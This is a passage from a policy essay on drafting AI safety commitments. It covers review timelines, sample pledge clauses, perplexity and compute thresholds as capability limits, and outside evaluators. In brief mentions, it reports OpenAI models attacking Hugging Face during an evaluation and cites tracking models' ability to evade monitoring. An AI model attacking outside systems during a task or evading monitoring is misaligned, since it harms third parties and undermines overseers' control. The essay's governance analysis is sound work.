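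| Reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports | After a report, due every three to six months | No |

The privacy assessors are the slowest of these bodies. If Meta launched a chatbot just after an assessment, nearly two years could pass before the next one, and by then Meta might have replaced the underlying model several times. The assessor would still learn something about how Meta reviews new products, but too late to protect the people who had used the early versions. Meta's quarterly reports give its assessor some information sooner, but they don't bring forward the full assessment.

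Google's committee should become faster now that it has members, contracts and a budget, but contested questions will still take a while. Google has 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint that reaches its compliance officer. The committee can then investigate, with no deadline, and the plaintiffs have to decide whether to go to court. Mehta settled the dispute over confidential evidence in four weeks, which is quick for a court, but a competitor could release a new model in that time.

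METR's reviews are faster than the privacy assessments, but they generally come after people have started using the models, so they are more useful for correcting a company's general approach than for catching a danger in a particular release. Anthropic could ask for a review before each launch, but it would then have to delay releases or give the reviewers very little time.

Only OpenAI's safety committee can make a binding decision before a release. It also has the closest ties to the company it supervises, and the two are connected because its members already have access to OpenAI's plans and staff. Google and the plaintiffs, by contrast, spent months negotiating the terms on which outsiders could start work. An outside body with standing access and a contract signed in advance could probably act nearly as fast as the committee.

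A slow decision also does less damage if the commitment specifies what happens in the meantime, as the court judgment against Google does for disputes about search advertising. If Google believes a competitor has broken its license terms, Google must warn the plaintiffs before taking action. If they object and go to court, Google has to wait at least two weeks, and longer if the judge intervenes. The competitor keeps its ads during that time, so Google gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

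## Drafting an AI safety commitment that still applies to later systems

A commitment can specify in advance what happens during a dispute over its meaning, as the Google judgment does for search advertising. It can also settle many of the other questions in these cases. The clauses below are examples for an AI company's safety pledge and aren't taken from any existing framework. Each has a drawback, and there may be no company willing to sign a pledge that includes them all.

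### What the commitment covers

Drafters can define scope by what a system does, so that a new name or form makes no difference:

> This commitment covers any AI system that can answer questions or carry out tasks on a wide range of subjects, whatever its name, form or price.

Judge Mehta defined Google's AI products in much this way. The cost is disputes about borderline products. The sample clause also leaves out a specialist biology model, which could be more dangerous than any chatbot. A definition by effect would include it:

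> This commitment covers any AI system that could substantially help someone to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill to decide which models to block, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The trouble with a definition by effect is that a company has to test a model to find out whether it promised to test it. Effects are a better basis for deciding what the company must do after the test, such as delaying a release. The duty to test needs a trigger that is easier to apply, and the easiest is novelty, as in Meta's privacy order:

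> Before it first uses or releases any new or materially changed model, the company will write down its assessment of the risks.

If a commitment requires an assessment for every model, nobody has to decide whether a model is "frontier", the word OpenAI relied on when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. But a company that updates its models every few weeks would have to write a lot of assessments, and people who write many similar documents tend to stop thinking about them. The commitment could let the company write a one-page note for a model that is clearly weaker than one it has already assessed, which would keep most of the benefit.

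Much then depends on what counts as a material change, which is a good place for a list with a general clause:

> Material changes include further training, new tools, longer unattended operation, the removal of safeguards, and any other change that could significantly increase what a system can do. The examples do not limit the meaning of "any other change".

General words can cover changes that engineers think of later and a list would miss, but on their own they may be too vague for a court to enforce, which was Mehta's reason for refusing to ban circumvention. The examples reduce the vagueness by showing what kind of change the drafters meant. The commitment's last sentence is useful because judges often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the examples. People can still disagree about what "significantly" means.

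Internal use needs its own clause, because pledges about "releases" tend to leave it out:

> "Use" includes use by the company's own staff and systems, including for research, training and evaluation.

This is probably the most burdensome of the scope clauses, since it affects work that researchers do all day. It also can't be followed literally, because assessing a model is itself a use of the model. Exempting evaluations would be a mistake, given that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one. It would be better to let the company run an unassessed model only in isolation, under monitoring that can stop it.

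### Who settles doubts, and how the wording can change

The other clauses deal with procedure.

| Clause | Sample wording | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for doubtful cases | "If the company cannot show that a model does not need a safeguard, it will apply the safeguard." | OpenAI omitted a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex because it lacked clear evidence of autonomy | Many unnecessary safeguards while tests are poor |
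| Named interpreter | "[Name of body] will decide disputes about the meaning of this commitment within ten working days. The stricter reading applies until then." | The company decides what its own promise means | Outsiders need access to secrets, and they can be wrong |
| Clarifications before release | "A clarification applies only to models that the company first uses after publishing it." | A note published with a model excuses that same model | An honest drafting mistake binds the company for at least one model |
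| Amendments with notice and reasons | "The company will publish any change that reduces a duty, with its reasons, 60 days before the change takes effect. Additions may take effect at once." | A promise disappears on the day the company announces the change | Two months under a rule that may no longer make sense |
| Fixed review date | "The company will review every numerical threshold each June and December and publish the result. Thresholds stay in force if it misses a review." | A number stays in place long after it has stopped being useful | A regular opportunity to argue for weaker rules |

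The default for doubtful cases affects a company's incentive to invest in better tests. If the company may go ahead whenever it is unsure, it has little reason to do so. If doubt triggers a safeguard, a good test can save it money. But current tests often give unclear results, so the default would decide many cases, and the cost of the safeguard matters. OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add about 20% to computing costs, which seems reasonable when the evidence is unclear. An open-ended pause on the same evidence would be much harder to justify. A drafter could let doubt trigger monitoring and security measures but require firmer evidence for a pause.

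The clause on amendments should also say that any change that both loosens and tightens a rule counts as a reduction. Anthropic's new biology threshold, for example, did both in May 2026. This would prevent a company from using an improvement to hide a concession. The interpreter could waive the 60-day period if a safeguard turned out to be dangerous.

### If-then commitments depend on good tests

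A safety framework usually takes the form of what researchers call an if-then commitment, in which the company applies a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain ability. In a call for research proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy noted that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can support the same commitment, because the company has to act only if a model shows that ability. But such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations of AI capabilities were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

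The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one of the more convincing kinds of test. Novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success rate. This comes closer to measuring the danger than a written quiz, but it takes much longer, which was a problem for Anthropic's laboratory trial.

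If-then commitments also give companies a reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic used this as an argument for rewriting its policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI. Under the old policy, such a finding could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. Companies would have less room to avoid such a finding if the trigger were a number that outsiders could check, which partly explains the interest in measurable triggers.

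### Perplexity as a limit

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed a way to measure progress. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

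Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If a test passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, 0.84, is the log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.3, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better prediction, down to a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0 for a perfect predictor, so a company that accepts a limit promises that its models will not score below it.

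Small differences in loss can mean large differences in ability. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.1.

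Perplexity remains useful for longer than an ordinary benchmark. Understanding AI describes how MMLU, a widely used set of test questions, stopped being useful. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting their scores. A pledge from 2020 that applied to models scoring over 70% would now cover many ordinary ones. A pledge set at 95% would cover none, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can honestly score much above 93%.

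### Anthropic's objections to the measure

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as writing software. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method behind this index, which combines many tests into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

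| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model much less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any passage with that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because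 either choice could be innocent. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

Third, Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

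In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much AI progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He analyzed 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov is unsure of, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Progress under a limit could be faster than 6.9 points a year, because companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning.

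Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems. He wrote that comparing companies would be difficult, that the measure does not account for advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. He also wanted limits based on "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, was harsher about OpenAI's "evolving limits", which he considered a fancy way of having no limits. His criticism is fair until somebody specifies the first limit, who may change it, and what evidence would justify a change.

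Kaplan also proposed tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers than loss is, but two of them are harder to measure, as Anthropic found with its own threshold for automated research.

A drafter doesn't have to choose between the measures. Kaplan observed that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most. That makes low loss a good reason to start testing and high loss a poor reason to skip it. A clause can therefore use several triggers and let any one of them start the duty:

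> The company will fully assess a system when that system has a lower loss than every system the company has fully assessed, scores at least five points higher on the agreed capability index than the last system the company fully assessed, or has gone six months without a full assessment.

Any one trigger is enough to require an assessment, so a company that manipulated its loss would gain little unless it also manipulated the index. Even then, it could postpone the assessment by only six months. The drawback is more false alarms, because a harmless improvement can set off either of the first two triggers, and the third applies even if nothing has changed.

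### Why a fixed number ages

Models can reach a limit much sooner than its drafters expected. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the testing organization METR that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. A flaw in the measurement could explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of test data.

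The level of capability that a fixed numerical limit allows can also change over time. If Ivanov's trend held for two years, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 14 points on the capability index, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. A company could obey the same limit and end up with a much more capable model than the drafters had in mind.

Under a perplexity limit, a company can keep discovering better methods that it is not yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Capabilities can jump quickly if developers relax the limit or a company breaks it. Someone could also steal the methods before then. The researchers still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a temporary delay has value and developers could improve the standard over time. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research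 into better pretraining methods.

### What compute thresholds have shown

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a simpler number, the amount of computation used to train a model. A company can estimate this before training starts, so it can tell whether the law covers a model without testing it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and counts later training as well as the original run.

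California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations already looks out of date. On December 4, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. One such model could bring a company under SB 53, but the company's smaller models would be exempt from the duties that apply only to models above the threshold.

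McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about a ninth as many in two years. A developer could then build an equally capable model that falls below the law's threshold, and almost none of the law would apply to it.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues instead in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that the cost would fall on smaller developers and could help their richer competitors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as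 writing that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the lower threshold, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models while covering ordinary companies. As methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with less compute, and as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies start to exceed the threshold. Changing the number fixes one problem but worsens the other. Adding a second condition, such as SB 53's revenue requirement, helps more, though it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

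Lawmakers can also assign someone to review the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but the legislature has to make any changes. The European arrangement is better suited to a threshold that can go out of date within months. It also gives an agency more power over which companies the law covers.

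### A plain pledge and four systems

Many of these problems appear in a pledge as simple as this one:

> We will test our frontier models for dangerous capabilities before we release them.

Suppose a company tests a model in January, trains it with reinforcement learning for four more months, and releases the result in May as an update. The company can say that it has already kept its promise because this is the same model, even though the two versions could differ as much as GPT-4o and o3 do.

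Next, the company tests another model and publishes its weights. Someone outside the company then trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company has again kept its promise, although nobody has tested the retrained model, which criminals would prefer.

The company never releases a third model, but thousands of its employees use it to write software. Because the duty to test applies only to released models, the company does not have to test this one.

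Finally, the company sells a service in which 50 copies of a tested model divide up a task and work on it for days. Together, the copies may be able to carry out a cyberattack that one copy could not. But the company has not made a new model, so it can argue that the pledge requires nothing more.

A redraft might read:

> (1) The company will assess every covered system for the dangerous capabilities listed in its framework and for any other ability that could cause comparable harm. It will do so before its staff or other systems use the covered system routinely, before release to customers, and before publishing weights. Until the first assessment, it will run the system only in isolation and under monitoring that can stop it. (2) A covered system is any model, or any group of models and tools working together, that the company trains, modifies or runs. (3) The company will repeat the assessment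 after further training, the addition of tools or copies, longer unattended running, the removal of safeguards, or any other change that could significantly increase what the system can do. A short note is enough if the company can show that the system is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. If in doubt, it will assess the system fully. (4) Before publishing weights, the company will also assess versions that it has retrained to remove safeguards and strengthen dangerous abilities.

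| System | Plain pledge | Redraft | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improved by further training | Unclear | Covered by clause 3 | Whether a short note is enough |
| Open-weight model that an outsider modifies | Only the original version is covered | The company must test likely modifications under clause 4 | How much retraining the company should try |
| Model used only inside the company | Not covered | Covered by clause 1 | When use becomes "routine" |
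| Team of agents | Probably not covered | Covered by clauses 2 and 3 | Which teams the company must assess |

A company must compare an updated model with the last system it fully assessed, because small gains can add up. Suppose it releases four updates, each scoring four points higher than the previous version on the capability index. If a full assessment is required only after a five-point gain over the previous version, the company never has to do one, even though the model has improved by 16 points. If the gain is measured from the last fully assessed system, the second update triggers a new assessment.

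For open weights, the redraft improves the information available before the irreversible decision to release them, but it can't control what happens afterwards. An outsider who modifies the model is not bound by the pledge unless they have signed it too. If the outsider is another company that has signed, the word "modifies" in clause 2 makes that company responsible for its own version. Under the plain pledge, which covers only "our" models, the two companies could dispute whose model it was.

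The team of agents reveals a mistake in the redraft. Customers can build their own teams out of the company's models, and since the company runs those models on its computers, clause 2 literally covers every team that every customer creates. No company could assess them all. The drafters would have to add something like this:

> For systems that customers assemble, the company will assess representative teams at the largest scale its service allows.

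The company could then reduce its work by limiting how many copies a customer may run together, which would also be a useful safeguard.

Even after this correction, the redraft requires much more work than the plain pledge. A company with two new models and ten updates a year would have to write 36 assessments if each version went through all three stages in clause 1. Many could be short notes, but clause 1 would still delay some internal research, which would be the greatest burden for a company in a close race.

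### Enforcing a safety framework

Outsiders can enforce the redrafted commitment only if they can find out what the company has built. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Regulators can enforce these laws, but they can learn little from a public framework about an internal model that the company doesn't mention.

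Williams and Freund make a similar point about Anthropic's new policy. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. Each year, an outside organization checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. The reviewer only has to establish facts such as whether a report came out on time and whether the board approved it, which is easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. A company could therefore pass while making poor judgments about risk.

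Outside evaluators could check a company's safety practices more usefully if they had more access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several independent organizations work inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California officials proposed independent monitors for AI companies and emergency shutdowns in November 2026.

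A company that invites evaluators in can ordinarily also ask them to leave. A commitment could make that harder:

> The reviewer will have the same access as the company's own risk assessment staff. The company may end this access only for a breach of confidentiality, and will publish its reasons within five days.

This would have helped judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, since the best evidence was inside OpenAI. It would also mean that more people could leak or steal valuable research.

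### Whether strict terms do more harm than good

Strict terms may discourage companies from signing, or hold those that do sign to rules that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's experience supports both concerns. It dropped its main promise partly because it feared falling behind less careful competitors, and some of its early rules proved unworkable.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept much of this reasoning. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used its exception for competitors' behavior, or dropped it and explained why. They thought that pausing would have made Anthropic lose its position, and that using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred the open rewrite because they thought being honest was better than keeping promises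 that a company won't follow.

But that argument applies to promises a company is unlikely to keep, and most of the sample clauses are easier to keep. A company does not fall behind its competitors by publishing a clarification before a release instead of on the same day. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its competitors, through relatively undemanding steps such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability.

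The risk of locking in mistakes is also a reason to make a commitment strict about procedure and less specific about technical detail. Anthropic decided that prescribing safeguards for models well beyond its current ones was "overly rigid", and its difficulties with thresholds suggest it was right. A company can leave those safeguards unspecified and still promise to test every new system, give notice before weakening a rule and review its numbers twice a year. The reviews limit how long a wrong number stays in place.

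It is harder to answer the worry about signatures. A weak pledge with sixteen signatories may do more good than a strict one with three, especially if the three were already the most careful. Signatures can also mean little, since several of the Seoul signatories are missing from METR's comparison of safety frameworks. Drafters could make the expensive duties depend on how many companies accept them:

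> Clause 1 applies to internal use from the date on which five of the eight developers named in the annex have accepted it.

If the commitment took effect only when a fifth company signed, no company would have to slow its research alone. A count of signatures is also much easier to verify than the conditions in Anthropic's policy, which require strong evidence about competitors' safeguards. The drawback is that the fifth company may never sign, and every company has some reason to wait for the others.

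A law would remove that problem by covering all developers at once. Williams and Freund argued in March that if Anthropic really believed competition was the obstacle, it should push harder for regulation. By October Anthropic had drafted a federal bill, and Sacks's reaction shows that the same disagreement about strictness extends to legislation. Because companies can't opt out of a statute the way they can decline a voluntary pledge they consider too broad, its drafters have more reason to get the scope right and to provide a quick way to correct it.
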